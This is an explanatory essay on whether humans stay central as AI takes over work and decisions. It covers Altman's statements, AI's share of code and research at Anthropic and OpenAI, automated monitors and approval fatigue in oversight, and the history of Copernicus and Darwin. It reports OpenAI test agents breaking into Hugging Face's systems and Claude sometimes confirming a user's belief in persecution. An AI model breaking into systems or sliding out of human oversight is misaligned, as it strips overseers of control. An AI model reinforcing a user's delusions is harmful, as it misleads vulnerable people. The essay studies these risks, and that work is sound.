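# Will humans remain the central actors in a world where AI does most of the work?

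## What would it mean for humans to remain the central actors?

People have always done the work and made the decisions in running economies and governments. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) are now trying to build systems that could take over most of that work and much of the decision-making. Executives, economists, philosophers and critics of the industry disagree about whether humans would then still be the central actors. Some of the disagreement arises because "central" has at least four meanings.

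In July 2025, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said on the comedian Theo Von's podcast that all of human history suggests people find a way to put themselves at the centre of the story and feel good about it. Even once AI does what humans used to do, he said, people will tell the story so that they still "feel like the main characters". Lichtenberg (2025), in the Fortune article *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity*, reported that Altman expected people to stay the main characters "in an important sense". Lichtenberg also observed that neither Altman nor Von discussed the possibility that AI might turn humans into supporting characters.

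Altman backed the remark with a comparison from astronomy. As Harvey (2025) summarised it in *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild*, Altman argued that humanity coped with learning that Earth is not the centre of the universe and will cope with superintelligent AI in the same way. Whether people took the astronomers' news so well is a separate historical question. A panel at Harvard also discussed the "Copernican moment" of the AI age and asked what place people have when they are no longer "solely" at the centre of things, as the Harvard Gazette reported in *Is there a philosopher in the house?* (2026).

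Altman's second argument is about whom people pay attention to. In October 2025 he told the economist Tyler Cowen that an AI would one day write a poem that deserves ten out of ten and that Cowen would not care, because people who love great art care that a person made it. The transcript, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), then turns to chess, where programs play far better than any human, yet the best players still want above all to beat the person across the board, and watching two programs play each other soon gets dull. In September 2026, at a conference called Dreamforce run by the software company Salesforce, Altman said, "We will stay in an extremely human-centric world, no matter what technology does," according to TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says 'the world is right to be afraid'* (2026).

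Unlike the argument from astronomy, this one would let people keep an occupation as well as a good opinion of themselves, if readers and patients prefer a human poet or a human doctor. Much depends on how strong that preference is once the machine's product is better. Altman told Von that diners enjoy food from a robotic kitchen less than food from the man who has been making it all along. A critic on LessWrong replied, in *On Altman's Interview With Theo Von*, that the man's food is mostly just better at present, and that in ten years the robot will cook better and most buyers will want the better food. Chess, where spectators come to watch two people compete, may be a poor guide to what people want when they buy food.

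By 2026 Altman was also saying that humans should stay in control of AI. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and interviewers pressed him about control. At a G20 meeting in September, he said that people belong "at the center" of the economy, society and the world's decisions, and that running the future is a job for them and not for AI, according to Axios. The same month he wrote that "AI must always serve people" and called losing control of the future to AI "unacceptable", in a statement covered in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. In November he added that the need for human control "should ultimately constrain AI progress", according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

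The remark to Von predicted how people will feel. The later statements are about what ought to happen, and they make sense only if it might not happen. In an interview that TechRadar reported in *'We can't get it back'*, Altman described how it might not: people could "intentionally or accidentally" hand the future to systems far more capable than themselves and be unable to get it back.

### Four senses of "central"

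A person, or humanity as a whole, can be central in any of these ways:

- by doing the work, so that the supply of goods, discoveries and care depends on human effort;
- by making the decisions, so that human choices settle what happens;
- by being served, in the way that a hospital exists for its patients;
- by being the subject of the story, the one whom the news, the history books and everyday talk are about.

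Humanity as a whole has had all four, because there was nobody else to do the work or make the decisions. Individual people often have some without the others.

A constitutional monarch can be at the center of public life while others do the work and make most of the decisions. Walter Bagehot, a Victorian journalist and editor of *The Economist*, described this arrangement in *The English Constitution* (1867). He divided the government into "dignified" parts, which win the public's reverence, and "efficient" parts, which govern. Queen Victoria headed the dignified part, while the cabinet ran the efficient one. Ministers acted in her name, a household looked after her, and the public followed her family's weddings and funerals. She kept the right to be consulted, to encourage and to warn. Bagehot thought the monarchy's public role was useful because people obeyed the ministers partly out of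 reverence for the crown. He also thought it hid who governed, since much of the public believed that the queen ruled.

Humans could also remain central in a more passive way, as the people the economy serves. A wealthy retiree, for example, might live on shares in several hundred companies. Their employees produce her income, and she does none of the work. She decides where to live and how to spend her days, but has almost no say in what the companies do. The economy serves her as long as courts and governments honour her claims on it, and if they stopped, she would have no labour to withhold. Altman has suggested something similar for everyone. Harvey reports that he prefers "Universal Basic Wealth", an ownership share for each person in what AI produces, to a simple monthly payment.

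A manager may sign whatever her subordinates prepare. They collect the facts, choose which options to mention and draft the recommendation. She has the authority to refuse but lacks the time and knowledge to use it. She formally makes every decision in the department, but whether she really makes any depends on whether the outcome would ever have been different if she had thought otherwise. The same doubt applies to the "human in the loop", the usual name for an arrangement in which a person must review or approve what an automated system does. Altman told Cowen that he would like office software whose AI agents "work most stuff out and escalate to us when necessary", which would leave the agents to judge when escalation is necessary.

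In the same conversation, Altman said it would be shameful if OpenAI were not the first big company with an AI as its chief executive. Cowen had suggested that an AI might run parts of the company, but Altman meant all of it. When Cowen objected that the public role of a chief executive is becoming more important, Altman answered that he might stay on for the public-facing part, with the AI "actually making the good decisions, figuring out what to do". In Bagehot's terms, Altman would be the dignified part of OpenAI and the AI the efficient part.

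### Which sense Altman and his critics have in mind

The "main characters" remark is about how people will describe their place and feel about it. It could come true even if AI did all the work and made every important decision, and it would be false if people came to think of themselves as minor figures. The argument from poems and chess also covers some of the work, where the customer is paying for a human being. Altman's statement that AI must serve people is about whose interests count, and his statement that people should run the future is about who makes decisions.

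The critic on LessWrong was thinking of work and decisions. *On Altman's Interview With Theo Von* takes the remark as a plan for AI systems to lie to people, and for people to lie to themselves, about whether they matter, and rejects the idea that this would be fine. The critic replies to the astronomical parallel that little ever depended on Earth's position. People stayed at the centre of their own universes, and if there is no other life out there, Earth is still the only place that matters. One could add that Copernicus's discovery did not take over anyone's work or decisions. The critic also complains that Altman does not follow his own premises, because he expects AI that is smarter than any person and able to run OpenAI, yet goes on describing a world of humans with good tools.

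OpenAI now distinguishes between AI serving people and people controlling AI. On 30 November 2026, Altman called for limits on how smart superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond the most capable humans, may become relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI explained in an accompanying post that even a perfectly aligned system, one that pursues the goals people intend, could slip beyond human control. People could get what they want from such a system and no longer be able to change what it does.

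This is hard to reconcile with the idea of an AI chief executive. Altman told Cowen that an AI would some day "clearly" run OpenAI much better than he does, and wondered how to make that happen sooner. A year later he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said they strongly disagreed with the idea of gradually handing control to AI, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. The two positions are consistent if running a company is different from running the future. One of Altman's colleagues has explained how that difference might disappear.

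### Primacy, agency and AGI

Dean Ball is OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser on AI. In *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that OpenAI published as his own view rather than the company's, he asks readers to imagine a business whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts, allocate the capital and run the factories, all better than human competitors who also use AI. If people only slow such a business down, its owners have a strong reason to hand control to the AI. If owners do so throughout the economy, humans give up their central role in commerce, and political power may follow. Researchers call this kind of process gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence as AI replaces them in one role after another, without any revolt by machines.

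Human primacy means that humans, taken together, have more influence than any other beings over what happens on Earth. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, allows that people might "benefit tremendously" after losing it, if the machines held them in high regard. He still told a Harvard audience in October 2026, "I reject the forfeiture of human primacy," in a lecture covered by The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the "Human Chauvinism" Trap of AI*, an unfriendly review, says he wants human interests and human decision-making to dominate because humans built civilisation, an attitude he calls "human chauvinism". The review faults him for giving virtue and value no role in the society he prefers.

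Human agency is people's ability to make choices that shape their own lives and their society's direction. Business Today reports Altman describing it similarly, as the ability to make decisions, invent things and shape one's own future. He told Von that people really want "the agency to co-create the future together", and gave this as a reason for preferring ownership shares to a monthly cheque. The LessWrong critic thought it plausible that people want this but saw no plan for giving it to them. The critic thought even an ideal redistribution of the world's computing power would not be enough. One might agree because the retiree's shares let her shape her own life but leave the direction of society to others.

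Humans can also have primacy without most people having agency, or the reverse. If a handful of people commanded all the powerful AI systems, humans collectively would still have the most influence on Earth, but nearly everyone would have lost their say in how society runs. Altman lists this concentration of power as a separate danger from the loss of control to AI. Conversely, people might run their households and towns as they please while machines decide everything larger, which would leave them a good deal of agency without primacy.

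Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do, though definitions vary. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which ties the idea to the labour market. Sam Altman said at the TED conference that ten OpenAI researchers in a room would give fourteen definitions, according to Catorze's *Sam Altman*, a Catalan selection from the talk.

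All of these definitions concern what AI can do, not who will do the work or make the decisions, and so far use has lagged behind ability. Ball said at Harvard that if people who expected AI to displace humans had heard five or ten years ago what today's systems can do, they would probably have predicted much more joblessness than there is. Altman has also said that he expected GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, to cause much more disruption, very quickly, than it did, as TechRadar reported in *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'*. Neither man claims that the lag must last. Ball said that if autonomous AI companies begin to beat human ones, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window".

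## How much of the work and the deciding do AI systems already do?

Estimates of what AI does in the economy mostly count output, such as code, or the firms that use AI. Far fewer count decisions. The most detailed figures on both output and decisions come from AI companies, whose staff get the newest models first, so the figures describe the most advanced use of AI rather than the ordinary workplace. Outsiders cannot easily check them. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's CSET, notes that the evidence depends almost wholly on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

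### Doing the work

AI's share of the work is most visible in programming. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI wrote more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. The two figures are nineteen months apart, so they cannot show which company has automated more. The share is much smaller outside the AI companies. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, produced 4.5% of all public commits (saved changes to code) on the hosting site GitHub, or 2.6 million a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

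The share of code that AI writes can overstate its share of the work, because companies produce more code now that it is easier to produce. If engineers wrote as much as before and AI added four lines for every one of theirs, AI's share would be 80% even though it had taken over none of their work. At Anthropic, engineers' work does seem to have changed, because there is now so much AI-written code to check that human review has become the bottleneck. Anthropic explains this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that when one stage of a process speeds up, the slowest remaining stage limits the whole process.

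Most American firms do not report using AI. The share reporting AI use rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok cited in August 2026. The Bureau counts firms, so a florist who drafts advertisements with a chatbot counts the same as a bank that has automated its back office.

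Anthropic's September 2025 Economic Index distinguished between handing a task over to Claude and working through it with Claude. Businesses that connect their own software to Claude handed the task over in 77% of uses, compared with about half on Claude.ai, the website where people type to Claude directly. Those businesses were early adopters, and the data is more than a year old, but the figures suggest that people stop working through tasks with AI once a company builds it into its systems.

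### Making the decisions

In September 2026 Anthropic published a first attempt to measure how much of its AI research and development (R&D) Claude carries out, and how closely people supervise it. The company calls this measure the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research institute, that runs from AL0 to AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the main steps:

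- AL0: people do the work without AI.
- AL3, "collaborates": AI does large portions of a task under close human direction.
- AL4, "leads": given only a general instruction, AI can do most of a task by itself, with a person supervising.
- AL5: AI identifies a problem, works out what to do, develops and tests a solution and deploys it, with no human involved.

Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, so roughly two-thirds was at AL3. Anthropic found no area at AL5.

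When Claude "leads" a research project at AL4, its role is like that of a capable junior researcher whose supervisor provides a one-paragraph brief and checks in from time to time. Claude neither chooses the question nor takes responsibility for the result, as a project's leader usually does. Junior researchers do make decisions, such as which method to try or which odd result to ignore, and a supervisor may never hear of them. The 26% therefore reflects a real transfer of small decisions, while the staff still make the large ones about what to work on and what to release.

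The 26% figure is uncertain. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from Slack messages and other internal records, which may not mention every correction a person made. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that the field has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. A scale with discrete levels can also exaggerate a change. If a team supervises Claude slightly less, its work may move from AL3 to AL4, and all of it then counts as work that Claude leads.

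Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. They attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, also with much uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

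METR's findings on who decides were more conservative than the Index might suggest. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, human researchers remain in control and use the models mainly as assistants, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions "will play a larger role soon". In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. By his summary, METR found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

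Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model thought it made them around twelve times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered the informal polls with little thought and because one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential material, redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Readers therefore have to take METR's judgement partly on trust.

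Some observers expect AI to take over the remaining human decisions quickly. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's projection that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly approach full automation by the end of that year. Todd's projection extends Anthropic's internal data, so it has the same weaknesses. It also assumes that choosing research questions will be automated at the same pace as running experiments.

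OpenAI describes a similar division of labour. On 6 September 2026 it announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern works under human direction, and the company wrote that "people still set our research priorities". According to Help Net Security, people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. Counting interventions comes closer to measuring who decides than rating autonomy does, because people intervene when the agent cannot go on alone or when they want something different. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

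*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) tested agents on less well-defined work. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions judged the results and rejected both. Repeating one of the case studies with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave much the same result. Two case studies are too few to show how often agents would succeed, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since built stronger models. But the results support what METR and OpenAI describe, which is that agents can carry out a study but people still have to judge whether it is any good.

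### Does the human in the loop decide?

If people keep the job of judging AI's work, much depends on how well they can do it. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that an automated monitor checks each of their actions before it takes effect, and that it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. A second system checks the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, of which about fifty reach a human.

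No staff could read a billion decisions, so some filter is unavoidable, and that filter determines which fifty cases the reviewer considers. Altman wants office agents that work most things out and escalate when necessary, which would produce the same arrangement. People still write the filter's rules and can change them, but they cannot learn from the fifty cases alone how many others they should have seen.

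Elsewhere, the person in the loop is often just the user, who has to approve an agent's steps one by one. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this arrangement weakens the abilities it relies on. Their position paper draws on earlier research and reports no new experiment. They point out that users have to check the agent's actions for safety while trying to get their own work done, and that the agent's plan unfolds faster than anyone can read. After enough requests for permission, people stop looking closely at what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue.

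Speed causes trouble in other settings too. The Straits Times column *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* gives the example of military targeting systems, which can leave the final decision to a person but cut the time for making it from hours to minutes or seconds. The column adds that Amazon has reportedly begun to require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by their junior colleagues. This gives the decision to someone who knows enough to refuse a change, but it also gives that person much more to read.

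People tend to accept what a machine proposes even when they have enough time and the machine is wrong, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Drivers have followed satellite navigation into rivers, and students in a simulated fire followed a robot away from the exits. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) describes one of the more careful tests, run by Volvo Cars. Drivers on a test track spent half an hour supervising a car that steered and braked by itself very reliably. Then the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a large bag in the road, which the automation would not avoid. The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Of 76 drivers, 21 saw the obstacle but still crashed because they had not understood that they needed to act.

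Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton business school found something similar in reasoning, which they named "cognitive surrender" in February 2026. A person gives up control of the thinking and adopts the AI's judgement as their own. In three experiments, 1,372 people worked on puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong, and some could consult an AI assistant. The researchers had secretly set the assistant to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, compared with people who had no assistant, those who had one scored 25 percentage points higher when it was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback after each puzzle did not remove the effect.

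The experiments matter for human control because a reviewer adds something only when the machine is wrong, and in those cases the participants did worse than they would have done alone. The experiments do not show that people should ignore AI. It is often sensible to follow an adviser who is usually right, and the participants had little reason to suspect a trick.

Loss of skill makes such cases harder to catch. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more an automated system can do, the less practice its operators get, and the less able they are to take over when it fails. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) reported a possible example from four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. When doctors worked without AI, they found a growth in 28.4% of examinations before the clinics adopted it and in 22.4% afterwards.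 Since the researchers compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, changes in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

The evidence on skill is thinner for AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers trusted that an agent would follow its stated plan, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Busy people have always taken such shortcuts with each other's work, and Mitchell and colleagues are more worried about what happens when companies train on the results. If a tired reviewer approves a confident summary without reading further, and the developer counts the approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries, which make the next careless approval more likely. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and have not measured it.

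The paper also answers three objections. The first is that people may adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. The paper replies that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for habits to settle. The second is that better explanations might help, but explanations can be wrong and can raise trust where it is not deserved. The third is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. The paper replies that nobody has demonstrated such systems and that laws require oversight now. The reply about adaptation is the least secure, because people have had only a few years with agents and neither side has a long record to cite yet.

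Mitchell and colleagues think employers can reduce these problems. Reviewers could record their own view before they see the agent's, or regularly do the task without AI, much as airlines already encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally. A manager could plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether anyone notices, and could assign approval to people who don't gain from it. These measures take up time that companies hoped to save, and early evidence suggests that users dislike systems designed to make them rely on AI less.

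A reviewer who cannot really review may still be useful to the employer as someone to blame. In 2019, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish described how a person in a complex automated system may absorb the moral and legal blame when the system fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. She called this the "moral crumple zone". The manager in the earlier comparison, who signs whatever her subordinates prepare, would be responsible for decisions over which she has almost no influence.

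### Decisions in private life

People also turn to AI for decisions about their own lives, where no employer asks them to stay in charge. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. The two lead authors work at Anthropic, and the others at the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto.

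Under one definition, a person is situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Suppose a town proposes to clear a forest. A resident might come to believe that it is scrubland, be talked out of caring about it, or let an AI write a public comment that misstates her view. The definition concerns what happens to a person within their circumstances, regardless of how much power those circumstances give them. Losing a skill does not count by itself, so a sailor who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is not disempowered in this sense. The loss would count if people needed the skill to see their situation accurately, and a reviewer's ability to tell good code from bad seems to qualify.

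The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a person values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare it to a visit to the doctor, who controls the treatment and much of what the patient knows about it. This makes harm possible, whether or not it occurs. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one graded the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

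Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might distort a user's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At a hundred million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000. In these conversations, Claude might confirm a user's belief that relatives and intelligence services were persecuting them. In other conversations, users asked Claude to write their entire messages to a romantic partner and appeared to send them unchanged.

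If moderate cases are included, the rate was about 8% in conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% in those on health. It was below 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of all use. The rate was generally higher where AI does less of the work. Programmers hand over a great deal of labour but, by this measure, little judgement about their own lives.

Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of approving ratings than average. They also became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, but the mix of people who leave feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more. It is also unclear whether users who approve of these conversations are misjudging their own interests or simply want to defer to AI.

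The researchers also looked for cases where the potential had become actual, such as when a user acted on a false belief or came back to say they regretted a message ("it wasn't me"). They found a distorted view of reality in 0.048% of conversations and distorted action in 0.018%. They think both figures are probably underestimates, because users may never tell the chatbot that they regret following its advice, or may not realise that anything went wrong.

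The grading is less precise than the decimals suggest. The model's ratings came within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure would count "mild" as agreeing with "moderate". Chat logs also don't show what the same people would have believed or done without Claude, and better grading would not fix that. They might have asked a friend, read a horoscope or consulted nobody.

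## Did science remove humans from the centre, and how did people respond?

Sam Altman expects people to cope with AI as they coped with learning that Earth is not the centre of the universe. The best-known version of that history comes from Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis. In a 1917 essay, published in English as *One of the Difficulties of Psycho-Analysis* (Freud, 1920), he argued that scientific research had badly wounded humanity's self-love three times.

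### Freud's three blows

Freud called the first blow cosmological. People had believed that the sun, moon and planets circled a motionless Earth. They took Earth's central position as a sign of its dominance, which suited their wish to feel like lords of the world. The Polish astronomer Copernicus destroyed this illusion with the sun-centred system he published in 1543. Freud admitted that others had proposed the idea earlier, including Aristarchus of Samos, who said in the third century BC that Earth moves around the sun. But the blow came only once the idea was generally accepted.

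The second blow was biological. Humans had come to dominate the other animals, then denied that animals could reason and claimed an immortal soul and a divine origin for themselves. Freud thought this conceit had developed late. He wrote that young children see no great difference between themselves and animals, and that some peoples were happy to trace their descent from an animal. Charles Darwin and his fellow researchers ended the conceit by showing that humans descend from animals.

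Freud thought the third blow, the psychological one, hurt most. The ego, roughly the part of the mind that a person experiences as "I", assumes that it controls the mind and knows about everything important in it. Freud claimed to have shown that much mental activity is unconscious, so the ego "is not master in its own house". He compared the ego to an absolute ruler who relies on his highest officials for information and never goes down to hear the people. Reviewers at Anthropic who see only the few cases that an automated filter passes to them are in much the same position.

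Freud wrote the essay to explain why people disliked psychoanalysis, and by placing himself after Copernicus and Darwin he could attribute the dislike to wounded pride. His critics may have had better reasons. Psychologists now accept that much mental activity is unconscious, but Freud's claims about repressed sexual impulses have far less evidence behind them than astronomy and evolution do. He also quoted nobody whose pride Copernicus or Darwin had wounded. Historians have since looked for such people and have found surprisingly few in the case of Copernicus.

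### The lowest place in the cosmos

The literary historian Dennis Danielson thinks the first blow is largely a myth. In *The great Copernican cliché* (2001), he argued that people who repeat the story confuse geocentrism, the belief that Earth is at the physical centre of the universe, with anthropocentrism, the belief that humans matter most. By his account, most medieval writers considered the centre the lowest and worst place.

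Their reasons went back to Aristotle's physics. Aristotle taught that heavy things fall towards the centre of the universe, whether or not any large body is there. Earth, the heaviest of his four elements, had therefore collected at the bottom. Water, air and fire lay above it, and the heavens, made of a purer substance that never decayed, lay above them. The Jewish philosopher Maimonides wrote in the twelfth century that things become darker and more inert the closer they are to the centre. Dante put hell inside the Earth, with Satan frozen in ice at the midpoint of the universe. In 1486 the Italian philosopher Giovanni Pico della Mirandola called humanity's surroundings "the excrementary and filthy parts of the lower world".

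Early supporters of Copernicus described his system as a promotion for Earth. In 1610 Galileo reported that Earth lights up the moon with reflected sunlight, just as the moon lights up Earth. He concluded that Earth belongs in "the dance of the stars" and is not the sump where the universe's filth collects. More than twenty years later, a character who speaks for Galileo in his *Dialogue* says that Copernicans want to ennoble Earth by placing it in heaven, from which the older philosophers had banished it.

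Johannes Kepler, who worked out the shape of the planets' orbits, thought that God had made humans to contemplate the universe and that they could not have done this from the centre. He believed they needed to travel around it and observe it from different positions, as if from a boat. He also liked that Earth's orbit had Mercury and Venus inside it and Mars, Jupiter and Saturn outside. He felt sorry for the inhabitants he imagined on Jupiter and suggested that they had four moons as a consolation.

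Galileo and Kepler were trying to win people over, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence of what others felt. The arguments of Copernicus's opponents are better evidence. In 1640 the English clergyman John Wilkins, who defended the new astronomy, answered people who argued that Earth must be at the centre because it is made of vile matter and the centre is the worst place. These opponents were defending Earth's low position, which is hard to reconcile with Freud's picture of people clinging to an exalted position.

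Many writers on the history of science now accept that medieval thinkers saw the centre of the universe as a lowly place. Physics Today's *The Copernican myths* draws on Danielson's research and treats the story of Earth's dethronement as folklore. Danielson went further and, following the French historian Rémi Brague, treated the tenth-century Jewish philosopher Saadia Gaon as the only major medieval figure to link Earth's central place to human importance. Saadia reasoned that since the heavens surround Earth on all sides, the purpose of creation must be on Earth, and that humans are the only rational beings there.

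In *Was there an association made between Geocentrism and Anthropocentrism before the Copernican Revolution?* (2023), Ünsal Çimen disputes that Saadia was alone. Çimen points out that Pico, in the same speech that mentions the filth, has God tell the first man that he stands at the centre of the world so that he can look around more easily. Çimen also cites Thomas Aquinas, the most influential medieval theologian, who thought it reasonable to say that the heavenly bodies exist for the sake of humans.

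Pico is a better example than Aquinas of someone who connected human dignity with the central position. Aquinas based human dignity on the rational soul, which he ranked far above any star, and the soul's worth doesn't depend on whether the Earth moves. Pico valued the centre because it gave humans a good view of the universe. Kepler later gave the same reason for being glad that humans were no longer there.

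Jean-François Stoffel, a Belgian historian of cosmology, thinks both sides have paid too little attention to motion. In *A Persistent Myth* (2022), he agrees that the centre was no place of honour. But in the old system Earth was at rest while everything in the sky turned around it and met its needs. Many people took this as proof that the universe existed for them. Copernicus argued that Earth moves, so his readers could lose that privilege even while Earth rose in rank.

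Stoffel also explains how later readers misunderstood the old system. Medieval thinkers pictured the universe vertically, with God at the top and Earth at the bottom. Copernicans later pictured it as a sphere whose power radiates outward from the sun, which made the centre the best place to be. People who grew up with the second picture assumed that everyone had always seen the centre that way. For a time both pictures were in use, so readers could disagree about whether the same astronomical news raised or lowered Earth's status.

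### Pride in accepting the blow

According to Danielson's *The Bones of Copernicus*, the idea that Copernicus had humbled humanity seems to have appeared in France more than a century after his death. In a book published in 1657, the dramatist Cyrano de Bergerac mocked the arrogance of people who think that nature exists only to serve them. In 1686 the science writer Bernard de Fontenelle published a dialogue in which a marquise complains that Copernicus had no great kindness for Earth, and a philosopher replies that he is extremely pleased with Copernicus for humbling human vanity. In 1810 the German poet Goethe wrote that Earth had been obliged to give up the "colossal privilege" of being at the centre.

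Fontenelle's philosopher enjoys having seen through other people's vanity and suffers no injury himself. Danielson suspects, though he says he cannot prove it, that this pleasure is why the story of humanity's removal from the centre has lasted. The story lets modern people believe they are special for having shown that humans are not so special.

Stoffel describes the same reaction more fully. Modern people tell a story in which their ancestors owed their dignity to a position that someone else had given them, and moderns gave up that position and earned a better dignity through courage and intelligence. In this story, the more it hurt to give up the centre, the more credit they deserve. People who take pride in the loss have little reason to welcome a historian who tells them there was hardly anything to lose, and Stoffel notes that historians have been correcting the story since 1936 with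 little effect. He also describes people who react with nostalgia or resignation instead of pride.

Freud's essay flatters its readers in a similar way. Those who accept the third blow can feel as clear-sighted as the first followers of Copernicus and Darwin, and the essay makes anyone who rejects psychoanalysis look too vain to face the truth.

### Evolution as a ladder

Darwin's theory should have been harder to interpret as flattering to humans. Individuals of a species differ slightly, and the differences that help them survive and reproduce in their surroundings spread. Darwin called this process natural selection, and it isn't directed towards producing humans. Cave fish that lost their eyes adapted to their surroundings just as apes with larger brains did. Over time, the process produces a branching tree of millions of species, of which humans are one.

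Many of Darwin's readers accepted evolution without accepting this account of it, as the historian Peter Bowler argued in *The Non-Darwinian Revolution* (1988). In *Revisiting the Eclipse of Darwinism*, he calls Darwin a catalyst who shocked everyone into action with a theory too radical for them to accept as written. People's view of the world therefore changed much less than it would have if all Darwin's supporters had believed that evolution had no progress or purpose.

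Many people imagined a ladder instead of the tree. Bowler (2009) describes the ladder as the simplest model of progress, a single line of advance from lower forms to higher ones. The ladder was older than Darwin's theory. Medieval scholars had ranked everything in a "chain of being" that ran from minerals up through plants, animals and humans to the angels and God. In the eighteenth century some naturalists turned this ranking into a sequence in time. *From the Chain of Being to the Ladder of Creation* explains that this allowed them to see the history of life as the Creator's orderly plan for the eventual appearance of humankind. A reader who already believed in such a plan could learn that humans had descended from apes and still regard humans as the point of the whole process.

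Others kept a purpose in evolution by explaining differently how it works. The American botanist Asa Gray, a friend of Darwin's, suggested that God had led variation along beneficial lines. Darwin replied by comparing variations to stones under a cliff. A builder may find some of them useful, but nobody would say that they had broken into those shapes for the builder's sake. Some biologists proposed that species have a built-in tendency to develop in a certain direction. Bowler attributes much of this work to a wish for moral direction, which is hard to find in a process of trial and error driven by struggle.

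Darwin gave such readers some encouragement. Near the end of *The Descent of Man* (1871), he allowed people some pride in having risen to "the very summit of the organic scale", though he had written in a private notebook that it was absurd to call one animal higher than another.

Freud was right that Darwin had overturned a belief about human origins. Within about fifteen years of *On the Origin of Species* (1859), most biologists accepted that species share common ancestors. But Freud wrote only about human kinship with animals, which many people could accept as long as they still saw humans as the goal of evolution. Natural selection was the more damaging idea because it gave evolution no goal, and biologists did not generally accept it as the main cause of adaptation until the 1930s and 1940s.

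### Wallace puts humans back at the centre

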